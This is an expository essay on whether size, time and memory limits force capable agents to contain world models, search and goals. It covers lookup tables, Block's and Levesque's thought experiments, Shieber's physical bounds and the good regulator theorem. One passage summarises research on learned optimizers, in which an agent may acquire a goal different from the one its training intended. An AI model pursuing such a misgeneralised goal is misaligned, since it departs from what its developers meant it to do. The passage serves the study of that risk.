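# Do resource limits force capable agents to contain world models and goals?

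## What it would mean for an agent to need a model, a search or a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and produces actions, from a simple thermostat to a language model that operates a computer. Good performance alone doesn't show that an agent has a picture of its surroundings, a way of working out where its actions lead, or something it is trying to bring about, although people tend to credit capable systems with all three. Any finite stretch of competent behaviour could in principle come from a stored list of answers, without any of these.

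Nobody builds capable systems as lookup tables, because the tables would be far too long. Pollett (2022), in lecture notes for an AI course, describes the key challenge of the field as getting rational behaviour from "a smallish program rather than a vast table". It is an open question whether any program small enough to exist must hold a model of its world and pursue goals with it. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) describes the view that large language models are glorified tables, which succeed at a task if and only if their training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Others suspect that whatever behaves like an agent is probably built like one inside. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, calls this a "pre-formal conjecture". It adds that the conjecture's failure would be interesting too, since there could then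 be systems that perform reliably in many environments and are less dangerous because they lack an agent's internal structure.

### Behaviour, program and machine

An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps everything it has observed so far to its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. A policy is a mathematical function, a set of input-output pairs, so two systems with the same pairs have the same policy however different their internal mechanisms are.

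In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) distinguish this mapping from the program that implements it and from the computing device that runs the program, which they call the architecture. Their example is the square-root key on a calculator. An engineer could store a table of roots to fifteen decimal places, with a row for every number the keypad allows, or use Newton's method. To find the square root of x, this method starts from a guess z and repeatedly replaces it with z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. For x = 2, the guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. Both approaches give the same digits, though the table is enormous and the program takes only a few lines. The same program could run on a phone, or a person could carry it out with pencil and paper.

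This matters because length in bits and running time are properties of programs, not of functions, as *Behavior versus structure*, another Dovetail page, explains. Every computable function has infinitely many programs. Energy use depends on both the program and the machine that runs it. So a limit on size or time rules out some of the programs that would produce a given behaviour, and the question is what the remaining programs have in common.

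Watching an agent's behaviour does not show whether it contains a model, a search or a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two tic-tac-toe players. One runs minimax, an algorithm that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically until somebody changes the rules, for example by making three in a row a loss. The minimax player then changes its moves because it takes the rules as an input, while the table still gives the old ones.

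That test is useful in practice, but in principle a larger table with extra rows for the reversed game would pass it too. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses the same method for every conversation of a given length. No number of tests is certain to expose a table, but more tests raise the size of the smallest table that could pass, which is why resource limits matter.

### Tables, heuristics, searches and goals

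A *lookup table* stores a separate answer for every input or history and only retrieves it. Russell and Norvig's version uses the whole sequence of observations as its index, and they estimate that the table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. It would also take far too long to build or learn, and it would fail if the environment changed unexpectedly. They still grant that the table implements the mapping its designer wants.

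A *heuristic* is a short rule that usually gives a good action without predicting its results. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the example of "stay against the left wall", which always leads to the end of a maze without loops. An agent that follows such rules is neither a table of stored answers nor a planner, so showing that an agent isn't a table is only weak evidence that it plans.

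*Search* means choosing an action by generating candidates and comparing their predicted results while the system runs. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that whether a system searches depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, although its designer did. Their term "optimizer" requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. The two are better kept separate, because a search can serve a target that someone else supplies.

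A *goal*, in the strict sense needed here, is an internal representation of preferred outcomes that helps determine actions across many situations. Ordinary usage is looser. Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that the goals they list for their agents need not be inside the agent, because they only describe the standard for judging its design. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, have a stricter account, in which goals steer behaviour towards whatever would achieve them and combine with other goals and new knowledge. A classic experiment tests for the second property. The experimenter lets a rat learn where the water is in a maze and then moves the water. A rat that stops going to the old spot with minimal training shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there seems to be acting from habit.

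Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test is adequate. They examine attempts to find goals in behaviour and in internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, claims about goals are harder to establish than claims about tables or search. The strict definition at least gives an experimenter something to look for.

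### Three meanings of "contains a world model"

A *world model* is information about how the environment responds to actions. Zhu finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous" in current use, so much that even a bare policy can count as implicitly containing one. Claims about world models are clearer when they specify where the information is and how it is used there.

A world model may be *recoverable from behaviour*, meaning that someone who has only the agent's policy could work out how the environment behaves. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They prove that certain competent *goal-conditioned policies*, which receive a goal as part of their input and act to achieve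 it, determine such an approximation. They say their theorem shows that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

A model may be *represented inside* the system. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define this in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. The world W produces an input, which the network turns into internal activations Z and then into an output. The network contains a model M if some simple function g of the activations agrees with some simple description φ of the world, so that g(Z) = φ(W). The function g must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could compute φ(W) itself. Li and colleagues also want to exclude cases where an equally simple function could compute M directly from the raw input or the final output. A program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a table of move sequences would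 be perfectly accurate, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Their definition covers only the state of the world, not the effects of actions, which are all that the model in Richens and colleagues' theorem describes.

The agent may also *use the model to choose actions*. A network can store information in one half while its later layers use only the other half. To show that a network uses a representation, an experimenter has to change the representation and see the output change to match. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on product reviews in which a single neuron tracked the writer's mood. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

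An agent may also model its world well but plan so badly that an outsider cannot recover the model from its behaviour.

### Four claims and six limits

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together four claims:

1. The system is not a lookup table.
2. It has a world model, in one of the senses above.
3. It searches.
4. It has a goal.

A model, a search and a goal each need separate evidence, because a system can have some of them without the others. A robot that follows the left wall is not a lookup table, but it has no model, search or goal. A car's navigation program has a map and searches it, but the driver supplies the goal by typing in the destination. Altair's working definition of *agent structure* requires a world model, a planning process and represented values, and the conjecture that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure is about all three together.

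Several different limits might support these claims. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down a program and its stored data. Altair proposes capping it to filter out tables, since a table needs a row for every observation sequence and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. A cap that is too tight would also exclude every competent program. *Working memory* is what the program can write and rewrite while it runs, and *running time* is the number of steps it takes to make a decision. *Serial depth* counts only the steps that must happen one after another, however many processors share the work. *Energy* is what the machine uses to store and move data and to compute. *Training data and compute* limit which programs a learning process can find. To learn a table, for instance, the process needs a source for the answer in every row.

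### A maze of 100 cells

An agent in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, with walls between some of them, has four possible moves. It always sees which cell it is in, so a table of moves for a single target needs one entry per cell and can ignore history. (An agent that saw only the nearby walls might need its history to tell similar cells apart.) Storing one of four moves takes 2 bits, so the table takes 100 × 2 = 200 bits. A table for g targets takes 200g bits, or 20,000 bits if all 100 cells are targets.

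The alternative is a map and a planner. The map uses one bit for each side of each cell to record whether it is a wall or an opening, which takes 400 bits. Suppose the planner takes 2,000 bits. It searches outwards from the target, one step at a time, until it reaches the agent's cell, then picks the move that leads back along that path. The total is 2,400 bits however many targets there are. The two programs are equally long at 12 targets, and the program with the planner is shorter from 13 on. The exact threshold means little because it depends on how the map is encoded. This map records most walls twice, and recording each of the grid's 180 internal borders once would take only 180 bits, making the program with the planner shorter from 11 targets on.

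| Program | Bits, 1 target | Bits, 12 targets | Bits, 100 targets | Work per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 200 | 2,400 | 20,000 | one retrieval |
| Map and planner | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | up to 100 cells |
| "Move towards the target" | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 | one comparison |

The planner is shorter than the table but slower. It may visit all 100 cells to choose one move, and if it plans afresh at every step of a 99-move route, it makes about 5,000 visits, since each search is one cell shorter than the last. It could instead search once and store the route, which takes up to 198 bits of working memory at 2 bits a move. The table needs neither the search nor the working memory. A tight limit on size therefore favours the planner, while a tight limit on time has the opposite effect.

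The rule "move towards the target" may beat both. It always gives the right move when there are no walls and mostly does when there are a few, but a single U-shaped wall can trap the agent permanently. The left-wall rule does better in a maze without loops. Such a maze has 99 passages, and an agent following the rule uses each at most twice, so it reaches any target in fewer than 200 moves without knowing where the target is. Whether that is good enough depends on how much *regret* the task allows, meaning how far a policy may fall short of the best possible one.

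The smallest program is not always one that searches, either. In a maze without loops, the cells can be numbered so that each branch leading away from a chosen corner holds consecutive numbers. For each cell, the program stores the cell's number, the last number in the branch that starts there (7 bits each) and the direction back to the corner (2 bits), which takes 1,600 bits in all. If the target's number lies outside the current cell's branch, the agent steps back towards the corner; otherwise it steps into the adjoining branch that holds the target. This rule takes 400 bits, so the total is 2,000 bits, less than the map and planner, and each move takes only a few comparisons. The program has a complete map but never searches, because a person or a training process did the difficult computation beforehand, when numbering the cells.

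The full table for 100 targets contains a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, because 180 lookups recover the entire map. Each lookup retrieves the move from one cell to an adjacent cell. If the entry points straight there, the way is open, and if not, there is a wall. But the table doesn't use this model. Changing one of those entries can affect only routes to that entry's target, whereas adding a wall across an opening in the planner's map changes every route that went through it, whatever the target.

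If the walls change from one run to the next, there are 2¹⁸⁰ ways to place them, about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴, which is too many for any table to cover. A planner that receives the walls as input no longer needs the stored map. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a real case of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave a language model randomly generated grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with four possible moves and varying numbers of walls, and compared its choices with the best ones. Its accuracy fell as the grids grew and filled with walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The model can't be using a complete table, but it could be using a mixture of heuristics. Its behaviour doesn't show whether the errors come from a weak planner or from the lack of one. Partly for that reason, they also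 examined the model's internal representations, from which they could decode a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the target.

So far the target has been an input. The planner finds a path to whichever cell it is given and has no preference among cells, so it is evidence for a model and a search, but not for a goal. The same caution applies to a language model that carries out instructions. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found an internal state in a coding model that encodes the next sub-task before the model starts on it, and that triggers the same operation when they transplant it into another programming language. This state does affect what the model does, but in their experiments the prompt had spelled out the sub-tasks.

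A system with its own target would differ only in where the target is stored. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may head for either, and its behaviour in training fits both goals. In the 100-cell maze, storing a permanent target in the planner's memory takes 7 bits on top of 2,400, so a limit on size has little effect on whether the planner has one.

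## Giant lookup tables and what physics allows, 1956 to 2014

The lookup table entered the debate about machine intelligence as an objection to the Turing Test. Alan Turing proposed the test, which he called the imitation game, in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass by storing a well-chosen reply to everything a judge might type, although few people would call that thinking. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, treats this remark as the first sketch of the lookup table argument. The arithmetical objection that no such store of replies could exist came later.

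### Block's machine

In 1981 Ned Block developed the remark into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The paper describes the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically whatever inputs they received, yet process information differently. To show that this difference matters, Block imagined a machine that converses only by retrieving stored replies.

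*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes two versions of such a program. One uses a list of conversations. Its makers take every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and keep those in which the machine's side reads like an ordinary person's. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

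The other version is a tree with a branch for every opening message the judge might send. Each branch needs only one stored reply, perhaps the one Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have given, and then splits again for every message that might come next. McDermott points out that the two versions are equivalent. Because the makers fix the replies in advance, the judge's messages alone determine the place in the tree, so a list could store each reply under the sequence of messages that leads to it. Both versions are lookup tables indexed by the whole history of the conversation.

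Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the people who wrote its replies. He knew that the table would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and he considered redefining intelligence to exclude anything that large. But this change would concede his point, since it adds a condition on what is inside the machine. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the table could fit into a space the size of a human head.

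McDermott estimates how large it would be. If the judge may type 500 characters at a time, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. Restricting the judge mostly to the 10,000 commonest words brings this down to about 10³⁶⁷. That is the number of branches at a single point in the tree. Over 50 exchanges it becomes (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, or 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which makes no difference to the argument.)

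Keeping track of a position in this tree takes little memory, because a number with 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ possible values fits into about 61,000 bits, less than 8 kilobytes. Nearly all of the machine's size is in the fixed rule that turns each position and message into a reply and a new position. Block's machine would therefore satisfy a cap on working memory but exceed any realistic cap on description length.

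### The Summation Room

Conversation is an awkward test case because nobody can specify the right replies. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses addition instead. It argues against the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room, answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook without understanding a word. When critics said that the man and the book together understood Chinese, Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque thinks that whether Searle would then understand Chinese depends on what is in the book.

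In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. The person uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty levels. They turn to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and so on, and copy out the answer printed at the end. Anyone who memorised Book A would produce correct sums without adding.

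But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque takes the universe to have 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The usual figure, given for instance in Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), is about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This strengthens the argument, since each atom would then have to hold 10¹²⁰ entries. A partial table would not help either. Levesque put the limit of storage in 2009 at about 10²⁰ numbers, and a book with that many answers would have a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the sum of a randomly chosen list.

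Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a 10 by 10 table of the sums of single digits, from 00 to 18, and four procedures:

1. Look up the sum of two digits in the table.
2. Add a digit to a three-digit number with three lookups. For 7 and 158, the table gives 15 for 7 and 8, so keep the 5. It gives 06 for the 1 left over and the 5 of 158, so keep the 6. It gives 01 for the remaining 1 and 0. The answer is 165.
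3. Add up a column of twenty digits, starting from whatever the previous column carried over, by using procedure 2 twenty times.
4. Work through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest.

The sum takes 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries, plus some scratch paper. Like the planner in the maze, the program is short but needs more time and working memory. Levesque holds that someone who memorises Book B really learns to add, even without having heard of addition.

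He then argues that no other small book could produce the sums without adding. He tries a few candidates. One uses a 100 by 100 table to handle the digits two at a time. Another chains together sums from a device that stores the answer for each of the 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Both turn out to be ordinary addition in a larger base, 100 in the first case and 10¹⁰ in the second. Once the full table is too big, he says, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and any procedure that does this for arbitrary lists deserves the name "addition", however bizarre it looks. He compares Karatsuba and Ofman's 1962 method for multiplying n-digit numbers, which takes about n^1.58 steps instead of n² and is still multiplication, though it is nothing like the method children learn at school.

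This is a good argument about addition because people call a procedure addition based on what it computes, so almost any compact program with the right results qualifies. But "search" and "world model" name particular kinds of mechanism. In the maze of 100 cells, the program with numbered cells was shorter than the one with a map and planner, and it never searched. Showing that a navigator isn't a lookup table doesn't rule out either program.

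Levesque extends his conclusion to Chinese by challenging Searle. If nobody can fake a 12-digit answer to a 200-digit message, he asks, why suppose that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation, which is far more complicated? He grants that restricted conversations are easy to fake, since a program that only says "I love the Yankees!" may pass for a fanatical baseball fan. For unrestricted conversations, his challenge is convincing against lookup tables but less so against every other possible trick, because nobody can write out the small books for Chinese and inspect them, as Levesque did for sums.

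### How long a table could keep talking

Shieber (2007) calculated that a lookup table limited only by physics could sustain a conversation for less than a minute. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) refined the figure.

The calculation starts from the rate of speech. People speak about 200 words a minute, and English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or 5 bits per word. (One might expect more, but most letters are easy to guess from the ones before.) That makes 200 × 5 / 60, or about 16.7 bits per second. The number of different conversations that last t seconds is then about 2^(16.7t). A table needs at least one bit for each, so a store of M bits is full when 2^(16.7t) = M, which gives

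t = log₂(M) / 16.7.

For M, Shieber takes a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light years, half the distance that light could have travelled since the Big Bang. He fills it at a density of one bit per Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. This is far more than physics allows, because matter packed with information so densely would collapse under its own gravity. The sphere holds about 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is 610, which divided by 16.7 gives about 37 seconds.

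Such a table would also be useless, since an answer stored at its edge would take 6.9 billion years to reach the centre. Suppose a signal has to make that trip once before the test ends. The radius in light-seconds can then be no greater than t, and the equation becomes

t = log₂(4.8 × 10¹³¹ × t³) / 16.7,

where the large number is how many bits fit into a sphere with a radius of one light-second. The solution is about 27 seconds. The age of the universe has dropped out, and the store is now a ball about 8 million kilometres in radius, some 21 times the distance to the Moon.

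Research on quantum gravity suggests that the information in a region can't exceed a limit set by its surface area. This changes the t³ to t², with a smaller constant in front, and lowers the answer by a third to about 18 seconds. The limit holds however finely matter divides, so Shieber had already used it in 2007 against Block's appeal to infinitely divisible matter. Block can still say that his machine is logically possible, and Shieber agrees.

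| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Fills the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| A signal must travel from edge to centre during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, with information limited by surface area | 18.1 seconds |
| The size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
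| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The results barely change because t depends on the logarithm of the storage. Ten times as much storage adds a fifth of a second. Shieber's calculation inverts the Planck length incorrectly, using 1.616 × 10³⁵ Planck lengths to the metre instead of 6.2 × 10³⁴. The universe therefore holds about 18 times less than he says, but correcting this takes only a quarter of a second off the 37 seconds. In the 2007 paper he supposed that the storage estimate was wrong by a thousand orders of magnitude. Even then, a conversation of 800 words, about four minutes, would be too long for the table.

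This argument assumes that the table must cover every conversation, but a judge sees only a few. A cheat who knew the questions in advance could use a very short table. Shieber's answer is to choose the tests at random. A machine that could pass fewer than half of all possible tests has a chance below e^(−k/16) of passing three quarters of k random ones. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The evidence against a table is therefore statistical, but it soon becomes overwhelming as the number of tests grows. Covering only half of all conversations doesn't help much either, since halving the table saves one bit, or 0.06 seconds of conversation.

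The formula also applies to machines that exist. Choi puts the size of a large language model at about 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers). At 16 bits each, that is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 44. A strict table of that size with one-bit answers could cover every conversation of up to about nine words. Models of this size reply sensibly to much longer messages that nobody has written before, so they can't be complete tables.

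### Small programs that nobody can rule out

A program can be far smaller than Block's machine and still seem to be made of stored answers. In McDermott's example, the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks for the name. A strict table needs a separate subtree for each possible name, but a program that keeps the name in a register, a slot in its working memory, needs only one. Block suggested that a few trees and a collection of such tricks might be enough to imitate ordinary people. McDermott replies that nobody has found tricks that substantially reduce the figure of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ without doing real research on how to represent knowledge and follow a topic. It is hard to say how much of a program built on that research would still be a lookup table.

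The physical limits therefore rule out strict lookup tables but not loose ones. Shieber's bound doesn't refute the view that language models are glorified tables, because that view requires only that the training data contain "sufficiently similar" tasks, not identical ones. A program that recognises similar tasks and adapts an old answer to a new one does more than retrieval, and how much more depends on its internal workings.

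Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the lookup table to argue against people who think that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. He assumes, generously, that one person needs at most 10²⁰ bits of conversation to be satisfied that another is conscious. A table that gives the next reply for every possible history up to that length is finite, so a computer could run it in principle, although it wouldn't fit into the observable universe. Anyone who thinks that machines can't pass therefore has to argue from resource limits, by claiming that every program that passes needs running time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, so that the giant table is essentially the best one can do.

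Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim. People converse using brains with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, which suggests that something much smaller than the table would be enough. Even if the claim were true, nobody could prove it with current mathematics. Complexity theorists can't even prove that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check.

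It is also hard to prove that every compact program that converses well contains a world model. That is a claim about all programs below a certain size, and mathematicians have few tools for proving such claims about open-ended tasks. People instead offer an inference to the best explanation. As Aaronson reports it, Searle's critics say that we can only explain how a program could be so compact by supposing that it has "representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning" and other features of a mind. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it. The inference is reasonable when nobody can think of another explanation, but it is much weaker than the arithmetic that rules out the lookup table.

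Aaronson also passes on a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai: an efficient program that passes the test might exist, but finding it would take exponential resources, so people might never be able to write it. Language models that hold long conversations suggest that training can get a good part of the way. Still, a small program can exist that no designer or learning process could find, so a limit on size and a limit on training may select quite different programs.

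### A table compiled from a mind

Block assumed that his machine has no mind. McDermott's main argument is that Block wasn't entitled to this assumption. Block imagined people filling in the table, and McDermott begins by ruling this out. If a crowd of actors wrote all the replies, the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay, and the machine would only be a recording.

McDermott therefore derives the table from a program. Suppose cognitive science succeeds and somebody writes an accurate computational model of Aunt Bertha. Its core is a loop that reads a message, updates the program's state and types a reply. The test lasts an hour, so the loop runs a limited number of times. Compilers can "unroll" such loops for speed by writing out the instructions separately for each pass. Because the number of possible messages is finite, the compiler can also add a branch for every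 message at each turn and work out the model's reply in advance. The result is an enormous nest of "if" statements that gives the same replies as Block's table.

No step in this process changes what the program does or requires any thought. McDermott finds no plausible step at which Aunt Bertha's model could have stopped being intelligent, and concludes that nobody can rule out that the table is intelligent.

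Many small steps can still add up to a large change, and the compiler does change when the computation happens, because it works out the replies before the conversation. Similarly, running the maze planner for every starting cell and every target would produce the full table of moves. The map could be recovered from that table, even though looking up a move doesn't use the map. Whether or not the compiled Aunt Bertha is intelligent, information about her world can be recovered from her replies, but any planning by the original model is finished before the judge starts the conversation.

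The compiler has to run the model through roughly 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations. Although the table needs no mind while it runs, making it this way requires one beforehand, so it is a poor example of competence that does not depend on a model.

### Memorising and knowing

Levesque notes that Book B, strictly speaking, only adds lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. He is willing to count this as addition because an extra page would extend it to lists of any length. Someone who had memorised the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nothing to extend, and he wouldn't say they could add.

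In April 2026 Choi made a similar idea into a formal criterion. A system *memorises* if its description length grows with the number of independent outputs it can produce, and *knows* its subject if its description length stays fixed while that number grows without limit. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. On Choi's count, a table of the products of single digits takes about 700 bits, and a table for all pairs from a 100 by 100 grid takes at least 70,000. Adding 100 bits of carrying rules to the small table gives an 800-bit program that can multiply numbers of any length. Block's machine memorises by this criterion. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table for conversations of just 100 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

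The criterion gives a strange result for the adding circuits inside computers. A simple circuit that adds two n-bit numbers is a row of n identical units, each of which adds two bits and a carry. Doubling n doubles the hardware, so C grows with n, and Choi concludes that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition. But a program that Choi credits with knowing addition may apply the same unit n times, one step at a time, keeping its intermediate results on a scratchpad that doesn't count towards C. The only difference is whether the repetition happens in space or in time, which seems a poor reason to credit only the program with knowledge.

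The adder would pass if we measured its shortest description, since "repeat this unit n times" is hardly longer for a million bits than for ten. But Book A would pass too, because a few lines of code are enough to specify every entry in it. Book A fails only if the criterion counts the mechanism as it is actually laid out, and then the adder also fails. Choi accepts that C depends on the level at which one describes a system, but answers that constant factors don't affect how C grows. That is true of measuring a network's parameters at 16 bits instead of 32, but the gap between a circuit's size and the length of its shortest description widens as n increases.

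Growth is also a property of a family of systems, but an experimenter usually has only one system, with a fixed size and a limited range. In practice, Choi suggests picking a problem too large for stored answers to be plausible and checking whether each step follows from the previous one by a short, regular rule. This is a sensible way to test whether a system is a lookup table, but it doesn't test for a goal, and Choi says that the measure doesn't require one. A pocket calculator that adds numbers of any length, given enough paper to write on, would pass without having a goal or a model of its surroundings.

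## When a controller must model what it controls, 1970 to 2025

Once giant tables are ruled out, the question remains what the smaller programs contain. Since 1970, researchers in control theory, the study of how to keep a system in a desired state, have argued that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Several theorems are described this way. Most define "model" so loosely that a thermostat or even a lookup table has one, but a 2021 version derives something more substantial from a limit on memory.

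### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary from shot to shot. The state of the bird and gun, S, and the hunter's response, R, together determine the outcome, Z, through a fixed rule, Z = ψ(R, S).

The paper first defines good regulation as keeping Z within a set of good outcomes. For the proof, however, Conant and Ashby switch to minimising the entropy of the outcomes,

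H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A hunter whose every shot passes exactly two metres behind the bird is a perfect regulator by this measure.

The theorem is that, among regulators that minimize the entropy of outcomes, the simplest responds to each state in a fixed way, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Suppose the response to some state varies, and that one response leads to outcome z₁ and another to z₂. If z₁ is at least as common overall as z₂, then shifting some probability from the second response to the first makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. With only two outcomes, for example, going from 60:40 to 70:30 lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator can't be improved this way, so all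 the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response per state therefore leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the regulator a function h.

Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". They infer that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations of their paper.

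But h can be almost anything. It can copy S, or it can be a constant if the same action works in every state. A lookup table with one action per state is also such a function, so every optimal table counts as a model. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models and dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex", but the complexity is only randomness. A regulator that tosses a coin between two equally good actions isn't a model, but it would become one if it always took the first action.

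In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper. Among other objections, Wentworth notes that the proof gives the regulator the state S directly, so it has nothing to work out. In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator receives only an observation X, such as a hazy view of the bird, and maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy, where utility is a numerical score for outcomes. The decision then depends on the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the possible states given the observation. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without unnecessary variation takes the same action after both.

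Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held for entropy. A regulator can maximise utility separately for each observation, but it can't minimise entropy that way. If it forces outcome A after one observation and outcome B after another, the outcome has zero entropy given either observation but can have one bit of entropy overall.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) solves this by varying one choice at a time. It holds the rest of the policy fixed and varies q, the probability of taking action r₁ rather than r₂ after one particular observation. The entropy of the outcomes is a concave function of q, so it reaches its minimum at q = 0 or q = 1. Randomising therefore never helps, and it is harmless only when both actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes. The argument works even when the outcome is partly random. A good regulator is again equivalent to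 one that calculates the posterior and acts on that alone.

Equivalence to such a regulator concerns behaviour, and Harwood stresses that neither this result nor the earlier ones imply anything about internal structure. A commenter on Harwood's post objected that a room thermostat regulates the temperature "without modelling or learning anything", and that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats. Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model, useful for thinking about agents but of little use to engineers.

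### What an integrator copies

Conant and Ashby considered regulation by error, in which a controller reacts only to errors as a thermostat does, "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They argued that it must always leave some variation. For example, a cow's brain can raise heat production when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. Cold-sensitive nerves in the skin let the cow respond before that happens. However, a controller that only measures the error can eventually remove it completely if it has the right kind of memory.

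Let x be the gap between a room's temperature and the desired one, u the output of a unit that can heat or cool, and d a steady disturbance such as sunlight. Suppose that

x′ = −x + u + d,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. With no control, x settles at d. The proportional rule u = −9x gives x′ = −10x + d, which settles at d/10, so if d is 5, the room stays half a degree too warm. A stronger reaction shrinks this error but can't remove it. With no error, a proportional controller would do nothing, and the sunlight would warm the room again.

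An integrator solves the problem by keeping a running total z of past errors, so that z′ = x. Suppose the controller applies u = −9x − 25z. The total changes whenever there is an error, so the system can rest only at x = 0. It does settle there, because x now satisfies x″ + 10x′ + 25x = 0, and all solutions of that equation decay to zero. At rest u must equal −d, so z = d/25, or 0.2 when d is 5. The same controller removes a constant disturbance of any size.

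A constant disturbance obeys the law d′ = 0. Once the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same law, z′ = 0, and holds the value that cancels the disturbance. In 1976 Francis and Wonham generalised this into the *internal model principle* for linear systems. If a controller completely removes every disturbance of some class, and still does so when the plant (the system it controls) changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the law that generates those disturbances. If d rises steadily at a rate c, a single integrator leaves an error of c/25, and the controller needs a second integrator to remove it. If d is a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

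The principle depends on how the disturbances vary and how the plant changes. If d were always 5, the rule u = −9x − 5 would work without memory. If a sensor measured d directly, u = −9x − d would also work, but a unit that delivered 2% less than the controller commanded would leave an error of about 0.002d, which the integrator removes.

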